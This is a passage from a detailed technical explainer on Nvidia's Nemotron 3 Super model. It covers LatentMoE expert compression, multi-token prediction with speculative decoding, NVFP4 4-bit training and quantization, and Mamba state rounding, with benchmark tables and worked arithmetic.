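They then trained two larger pairs of models. The first pair were Transformers with about 95 billion total and 8.4 billion active parameters, compared after 300 billion tokens of training. The second were Mamba-attention hybrids with about 73 billion total and 8 billion active parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The hybrid with LatentMoE is close to a shallower Super. It has the same token width and expert dimensions and also uses 22 of 512 experts, but it has 52 layers instead of 88. MMLU-Pro is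 a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU. The last three rows are averages of several tests.

| Test | Transformer, standard | Transformer, LatentMoE | Hybrid, standard | Hybrid, LatentMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.26 | 34.91 | 48.30 | 52.87 |
| MMLU | 58.95 | 62.23 | 70.10 | 72.11 |
| Code | 40.33 | 41.50 | 51.95 | 55.14 |
| Maths | 64.39 | 64.88 | 78.32 | 80.19 |
| Common sense | 74.32 | 75.18 | 81.73 | 82.10 |

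LatentMoE won all ten comparisons, by an average of 2.3 points for the Transformers and 2.4 for the hybrids. The paper gives one result per model and no estimate of the variation between training runs, so the smallest gains, of less than half a point, could be due to chance. But Elango and colleagues used training settings tuned for the standard Transformer, which if anything put LatentMoE at a disadvantage.

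They also tested a variant that needed less compute, with 512 compressed experts but without the fourfold increase in the number chosen. The hybrid version had only 5.9 billion active parameters, yet it beat the standard model by 3 points on MMLU-Pro and by about 1 point on both MMLU and code. It lost by about 1 point on maths and common sense. Much of the improvement on knowledge therefore came from having more experts to choose from, while maths benefited from using more of them at once.

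Nvidia's claim that the two designs are equally demanding to run held up fairly well in a speed test of the two 73-billion-parameter hybrids on a pair of H100 chips. LatentMoE was 4% faster with four simultaneous requests and 1% faster with 64, but about 6% slower with 16 and with 128. With a single request it was 12% slower, even though the design is meant to help when a server handles few tokens at once. Elango and colleagues suggest that better software could close these gaps.

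A much larger claim appears in *Think Smart About Sparse Compute*, on Nvidia's research page, where Elango, Bhatia and colleagues project a speedup of up to 3.5 times at equal accuracy. The figure comes from a simulation based on Moonshot's Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. They estimated that a standard version would need 350 billion more parameters to match the accuracy of one with LatentMoE, and simulated how much slower the larger model would run, finding a slowdown of 1.24 to 3.46 times.

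I would be wrong to treat the 350 billion as a measurement.

It is based on a curve fitted to the MMLU scores of six Qwen3 models without experts, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. Applying that curve to a trillion-parameter mixture of experts is a long extrapolation.

### Independent tests and the choice of 4×

The best outside evidence comes from *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Xiamen University, Soochow University and Tencent. They trained models of 3.4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, ran each configuration three times and averaged the scores on nine standard tests.

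| Experts | 3.4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.20 | 54.85 |
| LatentMoE, 2× compression | 51.39 | 55.96 |
| LatentMoE, 4× compression | 51.07 | 55.63 |

LatentMoE scored higher again, though by less than a point with 4× compression. At both sizes, 2× compression did slightly better. The difference of about 0.3 points is not much larger than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence against Nvidia's choice of 4×.

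Other developers have nevertheless settled on milder compression. Nvidia kept the factor of 4 for Ultra, which compresses 8,192 numbers to 2,048. Microsoft AI's report and the reference page *Latent MoE* give these dimensions for models from elsewhere:

| Model | Token width | Compressed width | Routed experts | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 4,096 | 1,024 | 512 | 22 |
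| MAI-Thinking-1 | 6,656 | 3,072 | 512 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 3,584 | 896 | 16 |
| Muse Spark Open | 8,192 | 4,096 | 256 | 8 |
| Marin Mochi | 6,144 | 3,072 | 384 | 8 |

Other teams have adopted LatentMoE, which shows that they find it useful but not how much it helps. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2. It attributes this gain to LatentMoE together with new attention layers, data and training methods.

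Wang and colleagues raise a more specific objection about the shape of the experts. An expert can respond to small changes in its input in at most as many independent directions as the smaller of its input width and its middle width. For a fixed number of parameters, this limit is highest when the two widths are equal. In their experiments, prediction error was lowest for nearly square experts, with an input width between about 0.6 and 1.4 times the middle width. Very lopsided experts did clearly worse.

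Super's experts have a ratio of 0.38, well outside that range. Their limit is 1,024 directions, while a square expert with the same number of parameters would have a limit of about 1,659. The 4× models in the comparison above had ratios of 0.63 and 0.67, so their scores don't measure how much Super's lower ratio hurts performance. The limit may also matter less in a model that combines 22 experts per token and is 15 times larger than the biggest one Wang and colleagues trained. Still, their results suggest that Nvidia could have got better performance from the same 112.7 billion parameters by giving the experts a wider input and a narrower middle.

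## Predicting several tokens at once

Nemotron 3 Super has a small extra module after its 88 layers that predicts tokens beyond the next one. During training, the model also has to predict these later tokens, a harder task called multi-token prediction (MTP). When the model generates text, the module drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them all in one pass. This technique, called speculative decoding, makes generation faster.

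### The training objective

Take the text "Restarting the Oslo server". In ordinary training, the model reads "Restarting" and learns to give "the" a high probability. With MTP, the module also has to predict "Oslo" and then "server", starting from what the main layers computed at "Restarting". Each prediction has a loss, which is larger the less probability it gave to the correct token. Nvidia trained Super on a weighted sum:

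L = L(next token) + 0.3 × L(later tokens)

The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, lists a weight of 0.3 for the MTP loss in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so predicting the next token remained the main task. The extra loss still affects the main layers, because the module can predict well only if their rows contain information about later tokens. Nvidia credits MTP with consistent improvements in benchmark accuracy and, in its developer post, with "measurable gains" on step-by-step reasoning, but gives no figures for either claim.

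### One draft and one check

Suppose that the model has just written "Restarting" and that the software drafts four tokens at a time.

1. The module takes the row from which the full model predicted "Restarting", together with that token, and guesses "the". From its own output row and "the", it guesses "Oslo", then "machine", then "now".
2. The full model processes "Restarting the Oslo machine now" in one pass, as it would a prompt. This gives its own probabilities for the token after each of the five words.
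3. The software compares the two. The full model agrees with "the" and "Oslo", but after "Oslo" it favours "server". The software rejects "machine" and writes "server".
4. The software also discards "now", which followed a word that is no longer in the text. The next draft starts from "server".

One pass of the full model has produced three tokens, two from the draft and one correction. If the model had accepted all four drafted tokens, the pass would have produced five, because the model's probabilities after "now" supply one more. Even if the model rejects the first drafted token, the pass produces one new token, as in ordinary decoding.

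If the model always picks its most probable token, the software keeps a drafted token only if it matches that choice. Usually, though, the software draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, and the check has to preserve those probabilities. Let q be the probability that the module gave a drafted token and p the probability from the full model. The software keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, in proportion to p − q.

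For example, the module might give "machine" 60% and "server" 40%, while the full model gives them 20% and 80%. The software keeps a third of the module's "machine" drafts, so "machine" appears 20% of the time. It replaces the other two thirds with "server", which raises the share of "server" from 40% to 80%. Both words then appear as often as they would if the full model had written alone.

The same sum works for any number of tokens. A token reaches the text through an accepted draft with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), which add up to p. A poor draft wastes time but doesn't make the answer worse. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the method as lossless. In practice, outputs may not match word for word, because rounding can differ slightly between a pass over one token and a pass over several.

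### From separate heads to a shared one

The technical report describes the standard approach as a set of separate prediction heads, each trained for a fixed distance. One head predicts the second token ahead, another the third, and so on. Four heads can draft at most four tokens. Running one head repeatedly removes this limit but creates a mismatch between training and drafting. In training, the head works from hidden states that the main model computed from real text. When drafting, it has to work from its own output after the first guess, and the software rejects more and more of its tokens.

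Nvidia instead trained two MTP layers with a single set of weights, which had to work at both distances. Nvidia says this makes the weights more robust to their own output. According to Nvidia's deployment guide for *Nemotron 3 Super*, the released files contain the layer once, and the serving software runs it once per drafted token. This allows a layer trained to predict up to two tokens past the next one to draft seven tokens.

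Nvidia says the acceptance rate for drafted tokens falls much more slowly from one position in the draft to the next than it does with separate heads. It doesn't report results for a version of Super with separate heads, so the benefit of sharing the weights is hard to isolate.

After reinforcement learning, Nvidia finished training with a stage it calls MTP healing. Reinforcement learning changes what the main model writes, so an MTP module fitted to its earlier output presumably predicts less accurately. Nvidia froze all the other weights and trained the MTP heads on responses the model had generated to prompts from the reinforcement learning stage. Because the main model was frozen, this stage could affect only its speed. Nvidia reports a significant improvement in the heads' accuracy but gives no figure.

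### Results on SPEED-Bench

SPEED-Bench is a test of speculative decoding by Abramovich and colleagues, who all work at Nvidia. Its main part has 880 prompts in 11 categories. The measure is acceptance length, the average number of tokens that each check adds to the text. For drafts of γ tokens, it is:

AL = 1 + a₁ + a₁a₂ + … + a₁a₂…a_γ

Here a₁ is the chance that the first drafted token is accepted, a₂ is the chance that the second is accepted if the first was, and so on. The 1 at the start counts the token that the full model generates itself.

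Nvidia tested Super with drafts of seven tokens against two other models with built-in MTP, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-R1.

| Category | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3-Next | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.78 | 4.32 | 2.99 |
| Mathematics | 3.73 | 3.89 | 2.98 |
| Science and engineering | 3.30 | 3.37 | 2.79 |
| Reasoning | 3.59 | 3.47 | 2.80 |
| Multilingual | 4.05 | 3.97 | 2.83 |
| Answers from supplied documents | 3.78 | 3.53 | 2.79 |
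| Summarization | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| Humanities | 3.26 | 3.07 | 2.67 |
| General questions | 3.16 | 3.09 | 2.63 |
| Writing | 2.99 | 2.69 | 2.41 |
| Roleplay | 2.82 | 2.17 | 2.19 |
| Average | 3.45 | 3.33 | 2.70 |

Super has the highest average and leads in eight categories. Qwen3-Next leads in the other three, including coding, which matters most for many agents. The scores depend on both the quality of the drafting and how predictable each model's writing is. All three models do best on code, mathematics or multilingual tasks and worst on roleplay, where many continuations are plausible.

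An average of 3.45 means that the software kept 2.45 of the seven drafted tokens, or 35%, because the average also counts one token that the main model generates itself. LMSYS (2025), the organisation behind the SGLang serving software, described an acceptance length of 2.4 as 2.4 skipped steps, but under SPEED-Bench's definition it means 1.4 skipped steps.

The later tokens in a draft contribute little. If each drafted token had the same chance of being accepted once those before it had been, that chance would have to be about 73.5% to produce an average of 3.45. The first three tokens would then bring the average to 2.67, and the remaining four would add only 0.78. The seventh would be accepted in about 12% of drafts. In separate tests of the other two models with three-token drafts, Abramovich and colleagues measured averages of 2.81 for Qwen3-Next and 2.55 for DeepSeek-R1, so drafting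 four more tokens added about 0.5 and 0.15, respectively.

### Why acceptance length is not speedup

Generating 3.45 tokens per check would make the model 3.45 times as fast only if drafting and checking together took no longer than an ordinary step. Simplifying a formula from Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, the speedup is:

speedup = AL / (γd + c)

Here d is the time for drafting one token and c the time for the check, both as fractions of an ordinary step.

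Each drafted token adds a little time. If Super's module consists of one attention layer and one expert layer of the usual dimensions, each run uses about 0.75 billion parameters, mostly in the output matrix. This is about 6% of the full model's 12.1 billion. If time is roughly proportional to the parameters used, drafting seven tokens takes about 0.43 times as long as an ordinary step. Even if the check took no longer than an ordinary step, the speedup would be 3.45 / 1.43, or 2.4.

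The check takes longer, particularly in a mixture of experts. Each drafted token has its own 22 experts per layer, and the chip has to read them even if the software then rejects the token. If the choices were random, checking seven drafted tokens would involve about 152 different experts per layer instead of 22, and checking three would involve about 83. Neighbouring tokens may share more experts than random choices would produce. But when Amankulov and Mamatin timed more than 900,000 rounds on another mixture of experts, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with a single user, the number of different experts in a check was the best single predictor of its duration.

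Reading extra experts matters less on a server with many users. With 64 users, each step already reads nearly all the experts, so the drafts add few new ones. Abramovich and colleagues consider mixtures of experts well suited to speculative decoding even in large batches, because each token uses only a few experts and so the chip rarely runs out of arithmetic capacity. But a large enough batch can use up that capacity. A server with 256 users normally processes 256 tokens per step. With seven drafted tokens per user, it would process 2,048 and discard most of the drafts. In tests of GPT-OSS-120B with an add-on drafting module, three-token drafts worked better in small batches, and one-token drafts worked better in large ones.

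Abramovich and colleagues' measurements with 32 simultaneous requests show how far apart the two measures can be. Qwen3-Next gained 2.81 tokens per check but ran only 1.20 times as fast, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 2.55 and ran 1.45 times as fast. (The two ran on different serving software, which may explain part of this.)

### Nvidia's claims and users' measurements

In its developer post, Nvidia claims "up to 3x wall-clock speedups" for structured output such as code and tool calls, but doesn't give test conditions. By the estimate above, a 3x speedup with seven drafted tokens would require an acceptance length of at least 4.3, and Super averages 3.78 on coding. Tool calls in a rigid format could be predictable enough to reach 4.3, but ordinary code probably isn't.

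The technical report also has curves of total throughput against speed per user for the NVFP4 version on one B300 chip, with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The curves cover MTP turned off and drafts of one and three tokens. Drafts of three gave the best results, with the chip producing more tokens in total at any given speed per user than with MTP off. Nvidia doesn't state the size of the gain in the text.

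The most detailed user test is a forum post from about June 2026, *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 + MTP on 4× DGX Spark*. The author ran the model on four linked DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop computers, and measured these speeds in tokens per second:

| Setting | Tokens per check | One request | Eight requests, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 1 | 31.7 | 146.3 |
| Three drafting steps | about 2.7 | 54.0 | 199.7 |
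| Five drafting steps | about 3.0 | 51.5 | 152.7 |

With three steps, MTP made a single request 1.70 times as fast and eight requests 1.37 times as fast. For the single request, each round of drafting and checking therefore took about 1.6 times as long as an ordinary step. Five steps gained more tokens per check but were slower overall. The total of 152.7 overstates the slowdown because it leaves out one request flagged for repetition. Scaled up to eight requests, it would be about 175, still below the result for three steps.

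MTP has a drawback specific to hybrid models. The software can't rewind a Mamba-2 state after a rejection, so it has to keep extra copies during the check. In the same test, with equal memory set aside for these states, the server could handle about 32 requests at once without MTP but only about 19 with it.

Another user reported in *PSA*, a forum thread about the DGX Spark, that MTP was consistently slower in a synthetic benchmark and slightly faster in some real work. Synthetic tests can mislead in either direction. When Abramovich and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B random tokens, it sometimes replied with a stock request for clarification, which was easy to draft, at 3.44 tokens per check. In another case it wrote a video game tutorial, at only 1.88 tokens per check. On average, random input overstated throughput with speculative decoding by 23%.

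Software problems caused some early failures. At release, MTP didn't work with the FP8 and NVFP4 versions in the SGLang build that Nvidia recommended, and users had to install a newer one. A loading error also left the MTP module without the model's input and output tables, so the software accepted no drafted tokens.

Nvidia's own settings draft fewer tokens than the seven used in the test. The deployment guide recommends five in vLLM and SGLang. In Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software, it uses three for quick replies and leaves MTP off in the setup for maximum throughput. Nvidia's later *Nemotron 3 Super* recipes for Dynamo, its software for large deployments, draft three tokens even with 64 to 192 simultaneous requests. But according to the accompanying notes, turning MTP off frees memory for larger batches, and the published speeds all come from runs with it on.

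SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Speculative Decoding* shows, for a rival model, how much the gain from MTP depends on hardware. On Nvidia's GB300 server system, at 93 tokens per second for each user, MTP raised throughput per chip from 2,800 to 10,224 tokens per second. On a workstation card, at 29 tokens per second for each user, it raised throughput from 974 to 1,372. A 3.65-fold gain is possible on the server because the comparison holds each user's speed constant, so faster decoding lets the server put more users on each chip before their speed drops to that level.

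Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model Nvidia released in August 2026, supports the drafting methods DFlash and DSpark as well as MTP (vLLM, 2026). For that model, LMSYS (2026) recommended DSpark for quick replies and no speculative decoding for maximum throughput.

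## Four-bit arithmetic in training and use

Nvidia used 4-bit numbers at two stages of making Nemotron 3 Super. It did most of the pretraining arithmetic in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, and after post-training it converted the 16-bit model into a smaller NVFP4 version for download. Nvidia tends to conflate the two in its launch material, but the evidence for each is separate.

### The NVFP4 format

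A 4-bit number in NVFP4 has one bit for the sign, two for an exponent and one for a fraction, an arrangement known as E2M1. It can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Because so few values can't cover the range of a real matrix, the format adds scales. Every 16 neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix has one 32-bit scale:

value = 4-bit number × block scale × matrix scale

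Suppose that the largest number in a matrix is 10.5 and the largest in one block of 16 is 0.75. The usual method maps the block's largest number to 6, so the block needs a combined scale of 0.75 / 6 = 0.125. An 8-bit block scale can't exceed 448, so the software sets the matrix scale to 10.5 / (6 × 448) = 1/256 and stores the block scale as 32. It then divides every number in the block by 0.125 and rounds to the nearest available value. Here are five of the 16 numbers:

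| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Rounded | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| −0.61 | −4.88 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 0.40 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest number, 0.03, has become zero because this method rounds anything smaller than 1/24 of the largest number in its block to zero. If the largest number had been 0.3, 0.03 would have been rounded to about 0.025.

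Small blocks limit the loss of precision because an unusually large number affects only the 15 others that share its scale. MXFP4, an industry format with the same 4-bit values, shares each scale among 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. Nvidia compared the formats in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Compared with BF16, the final loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

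NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number, including half a bit for the block scales. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic.

### How 4-bit pretraining works

Training a layer requires three matrix multiplications. The first computes the layer's output, the second computes how the loss depends on the layer's input, and the third computes the weight gradient, which is how the loss depends on the weights and determines how they change. NVFP4 training rounds the inputs of all three multiplications to 4 bits. It keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights because most updates are far too small to move a 4-bit number to its next value.

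Nvidia's method has four safeguards against rounding errors:

- The most sensitive layers stay in a more exact format.
- Gradients get stochastic rounding. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 with a probability of 80% and 3 with a probability of 20%, so it is right on average.
- Before computing weight gradients, the software applies a random Hadamard transform, which spreads large numbers over their neighbours. A group containing one 8 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers of size 2. Transforming both inputs leaves their exact product unchanged.
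- Weights share scales in blocks of 16 × 16. Training reads the weight matrix by rows in one direction and by columns in the other, and square blocks ensure that each weight rounds to the same value both times.

For Super, the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, lists these formats:

| Part of the model | Format in pretraining | Nvidia's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most matrix multiplications, including most experts | NVFP4 | |
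| Last 15% of the network | BF16 | Stability |
| Compressing and expanding matrices around the experts | BF16 | Little effect on speed |
| MTP module | BF16 | Keeps its predictions accurate |
| Attention matrices | BF16 | Protects the few attention layers |
| Mamba-2 output matrices | MXFP8 | Too many values round to zero in NVFP4 |
| Embeddings | BF16 | |

MXFP8 is an 8-bit format with a scale for every 32 numbers. The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that NVFP4 turned as many as 40% of the values in Nano's Mamba-2 output layers into zeros.

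If "the last 15%" means the last 13 layers, the model's dimensions imply that about 60% of the multiplications per token ran in NVFP4, so Nvidia's statement that the majority did is correct.

### What the training runs show

In the 2025 study's longest comparison with a higher-precision format, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter Mamba-attention hybrid twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, against 62.62 for the FP8 model, and was slightly ahead on maths. It was nearly three points behind on code, but Nvidia thinks this gap may be noise because one of the two coding scores fell at the last checkpoint.

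This model had no mixture of experts, and according to the white paper, the earlier work only simulated NVFP4 by rounding numbers to 4 bits and then multiplying them in BF16. For the Nemotron 3 family, Nvidia used real 4-bit arithmetic. The loss was less than 1% higher than with BF16 on Nano's architecture, and less than 0.6% higher on a larger mixture of experts with 8 billion active parameters. After a trillion tokens, a twenty-fifth of Super's training, the larger model's task scores were comparable to those of a version trained in BF16.

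Even a gap of 0.6% may matter, because closing a gap of one percentage point in the MXFP4 comparison took 36% more data. The value of 4-bit training therefore depends on how much faster it makes the whole run, and Nvidia hasn't published that figure for Super.

Super trained stably in NVFP4 for all 25 trillion tokens, but Nvidia noticed that a growing number of its weight gradients were exactly zero. When a weight's gradient is zero, the batch contributes nothing to that weight's update. By the end of training, this affected 7% of all parameters, or about 8.4 billion.

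Nvidia traced the problem to the experts, where the weights into and out of some of the 2,688 middle channels were all approaching zero. When a 16 × 16 block covers both strong and weak channels, the large weights set the scale and the small ones round to zero, like the 0.03 in the example. Gradients that pass through those weights vanish too. The square blocks that keep the weights consistent therefore make this problem worse.

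To measure the format's effect, Nvidia trained Nano's architecture on a trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and BF16. NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16. When Nvidia switched a half-trained NVFP4 model back to BF16, the count returned to the BF16 level. Many of the gradients that were zero in NVFP4 were also tiny in BF16, below 10⁻¹², and the released Nano, trained in BF16, developed the same fading channels later in its run. So 4-bit training seems to speed up a process that also happens without it. It is unknown how much useful capacity Super lost this way.

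Nvidia also tested whether a higher-precision format would help near the end of Super's training. It switched a copy of the model to MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens and trained it to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved, but no task score showed a lasting gain, so Nvidia stayed with NVFP4 to the end. This is decent evidence that a late switch wasn't worthwhile. It doesn't show what 25 trillion tokens of BF16 training would have produced, because the copy had already trained on 19 trillion tokens in NVFP4.

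There is no full-length BF16 version of Super to compare it with, and training one would have been very expensive. Without that comparison, Super shows that 4-bit pretraining can be stable at this scale, but not that it avoids any loss of quality.

Later research suggests that Nvidia's 2025 NVFP4 training recipe could be improved. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained Nano's architecture on a trillion tokens with that recipe and with a newer one in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026). The newer recipe ended less than 0.81% behind BF16, which was 0.36 percentage points closer than the 2025 recipe. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's recipe and 0.59% with a modified one.

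Agrusa and colleagues also found that the higher-precision layers are still necessary. With every layer in NVFP4, an 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens, even with the newer recipe. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first, so short tests may not reliably predict the result of a 25-trillion-token run.

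### Is the model native to 4 bits?

In its developer post, Nvidia contrasts Super with models that developers compress after training, and says Super learns to be accurate within 4-bit limits "from the very first gradient update". The 4-bit download does not contain the weights as training left them, although this description could easily suggest that it does.

Pretraining produced a BF16 base model. The finished model is also in BF16, so post-training apparently used that format. Nvidia made the NVFP4 version by quantizing the finished model, which took less than two hours on eight B200 chips and used 512 samples from the fine-tuning data to calibrate the scales.

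The formats in the download don't match those in pretraining either. If the last 13 layers were trained in BF16, so were the six expert layers among them, with about 17 billion parameters, all of which the download stores in NVFP4. Most of the Mamba-2 input matrices were trained in NVFP4, but the download stores them in FP8 or BF16.

Even after 4-bit pretraining, a simple conversion that scaled each block to its largest number lowered Super's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 72.9 to 70.2. Pretraining in NVFP4 may still have made the weights easier to quantize, but checking this would require an otherwise identical model pretrained in BF16. Super can fairly be described as "pretrained mostly in 4 bits", but Nvidia hasn't shown enough to justify calling it "native".

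### How Nvidia made the smaller versions

The FP8 version took Nvidia less work to make than the NVFP4 version. Nvidia converted the experts and the large Mamba-2 matrices to 8 bits and left the attention matrices, embeddings and output matrix in BF16.

Nvidia's first improvement was a better choice of scales. Mapping the largest number in a block to 6 isn't always best, because the four-bit format has no values between 4 and 6. In a guide to quantizing Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia gives the example of a block with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40. Mapping 40 to 6 turns 30 into 26, while mapping 40 to 4 preserves all four values exactly. For Super's weights, Nvidia searched for the scale with the smallest squared error in each block, which raised the LiveCodeBench score from 70.2 to 71.4. The numbers that pass between layers still use the simple method, because there is no time for a search while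 the model is running.

The other improvement was to keep sensitive parts in FP8 or BF16. Nvidia's AutoQuantize software estimates how much harm each format would do to each operation:

harm ≈ Σ (ΔY)² g²

Here ΔY is the change rounding causes in one output number of the operation, and g measures how strongly the loss depends on that number. The software then searches for the combination of formats with the least total harm within a budget, which Nvidia set at an average of 4.75 bits. The resulting model uses NVFP4 for all the routed experts, FP8 or BF16 for the Mamba-2 matrices, and a mix of all three formats for the shared experts.

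An average of 4.75 bits per parameter makes sense only if it includes all 512 experts in each layer. The parameters that process a given token average at least 6 bits, because the Mamba-2 layers make up a much larger share of them.

### Accuracy after quantization

Nvidia reports that the NVFP4 version keeps a median of 99.8% of the BF16 model's accuracy. The published scores give a median of 99.6% or 99.7%, depending on how one counts the parts of one benchmark, so the claim is close enough. But a median conceals the larger losses, some of which appear here:

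| Test | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 83.73 | 83.63 | 83.33 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.23 | 79.36 | 79.42 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.05 | 41.38 | 40.83 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 18.26 | 17.42 | 17.42 |
| Terminal Bench, hard subset (command-line tasks) | 25.78 | 26.04 | 24.48 |
| Multi-Challenge (instructions over several turns) | 55.23 | 54.35 | 52.80 |
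| Arena-Hard-V2 (chat) | 73.88 | 76.06 | 76.00 |
| RULER at 1 million tokens (retrieval) | 91.64 | 91.43 | 91.60 |

The largest drop is 2.4 points, on Multi-Challenge. This drop matters for agents, which have to keep following instructions over many turns. The FP8 version also lost about a point on this benchmark, which makes a real effect more plausible. The drop on Terminal Bench amounts to less than one of its 48 tasks.

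Some of the differences must be noise, since both smaller versions gained more than two points on Arena-Hard and quantization doesn't normally improve a model. In Nvidia's earlier comparison of quantization methods, scores on AA-LCR, a test with long documents, rose from 53.0 to as much as 57.9 after quantization. For most uses, the NVFP4 version is probably as good as the original, but anyone building a long-running agent should test it on their own conversations.

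### Memory and hardware

The estimates in this table multiply the total parameter count by the bits per parameter. The file sizes are those in Nvidia's catalogue, again read as binary gigabytes:

| Version | Estimate | Files | Hardware that has run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 16 bits | 241 GB | 247 GB | four A100s |
| FP8, 8 bits | 121 GB | 128 GB | two H100s or two B200s |
| NVFP4, about 4.75 bits | 72 GB | 80 GB | one B200 or one DGX Spark |

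The files are larger mostly because of the MTP module, which appears to stay in BF16 in every version, and the other parts that Nvidia didn't quantize. *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia's page for its small Jetson computers, lists only 60 GB for the NVFP4 version. That figure is too low for planning because it counts exactly 4 bits for each of 120 billion parameters, with no allowance for scaling factors or higher-precision layers.

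The server results in the table are from the cloud provider Lambda. Its four A100s are half of Nvidia's official minimum of eight chips for BF16, although eight chips leave far more room for users' caches. The NVFP4 weights would nearly fill a single 80 GB H100. On a DGX Spark, which has 128 GB of memory, vLLM can fit the weights and a context of 262,144 tokens, whose KV cache takes only 1 GiB in FP8.

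A chip can store 4-bit weights without being able to calculate with them. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, has no 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* recipes for large servers use NVFP4 on the B200 and FP8 on the H200. Even on the newer DGX Spark, Nvidia's deployment guide, *Nemotron 3 Super*, uses settings that select software called Marlin, which unpacks the weights and multiplies in 16 bits, so the format saves memory and reading time but does not speed up the arithmetic.

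Nvidia also advertises NVFP4 on a B200 as four times as fast as FP8 on an H100, a comparison that changes both the chip and the format. In Lambda's tests, two B200s produced 2,057 tokens per second with NVFP4 and 1,847 with FP8, while two H100s produced 1,116 with FP8. The newer chip accounted for most of the gain, and the format added 11%.

### Rounding the Mamba state

Each Mamba-2 layer has a fixed-size state, which the software stores by default in FP32, a 32-bit format, and has to read and rewrite for every new token. Storing it in FP16, which has half as many bits, should make this faster. But when Nvidia tried FP16 on an early version of Super, the model's answers to programming problems became up to 40% longer. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer on LiveCodeBench.

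| Weights | State | Tokens per answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | FP32 | 21,769 | |
| BF16 | FP16, nearest value | 29,812 | +37% |
| BF16 | FP16, stochastic rounding | 21,392 | −2% |
| FP8 | FP16, nearest value | 30,536 | +40% |
| FP8 | FP16, stochastic rounding | 22,159 | +2% |

Accuracy stayed between 72.0% and 73.2% throughout, so an ordinary benchmark score would not have revealed the problem. SciCode answers, which average under 4,000 tokens, grew by less than 3%.

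The cause is that each state is computed from the last one. If rounding adds an error eₜ at token t, the total error in the state is:

eₜ + Aₜeₜ₋₁ + AₜAₜ₋₁eₜ₋₂ + …

The shrinking factors A reduce old errors too, but where they are close to 1, errors fade slowly and pile up.

Rounding to the nearest value is especially harmful because the errors can all be in the same direction. Suppose a number in the state is 1.0 and each token should add 0.0003. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.001 apart, so the software rounds 1.0003 back to 1.0 every time. After 1,000 tokens, the number is still 1.0 when it should be 1.3. Stochastic rounding moves it up a step about 31% of the time, so after 1,000 tokens it is close to 1.3. Its individual errors are often larger, but they mostly cancel out.

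Nvidia doesn't explain why a drifting state makes answers longer but not less accurate. Perhaps the model loses track of what it has already worked out and repeats it.

Stochastic rounding depends on the quality of its random numbers. Nvidia generates them with Philox, an algorithm that scrambles its input in several rounds. With three rounds, answers were still 11% longer, while four or more brought them close to their original length, and Nvidia chose five. A 16-bit integer format with extra scales also worked, but it would have required computing and storing those scales, whereas Blackwell chips have a built-in instruction for stochastic rounding.

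The fix works only if the server software applies it. Nvidia's *Deploy Nemotron 3 model family (Nemotron-3-Nano or Nemotron-3-Super) on DGX Spark* turns on stochastic rounding with five rounds. The vLLM command in Nvidia's model card sets the state to FP16 without an option for stochastic rounding. Users who copy that command should check that their version of the software rounds stochastically, or use FP32, which makes the state larger.

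## Training for reasoning and tool use

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super in three phases: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). During SFT, the model learned to imitate example conversations. Much of this material came from other companies' open models, including one of the two rivals Nvidia compares Super with.

### Pretraining on 25 trillion tokens

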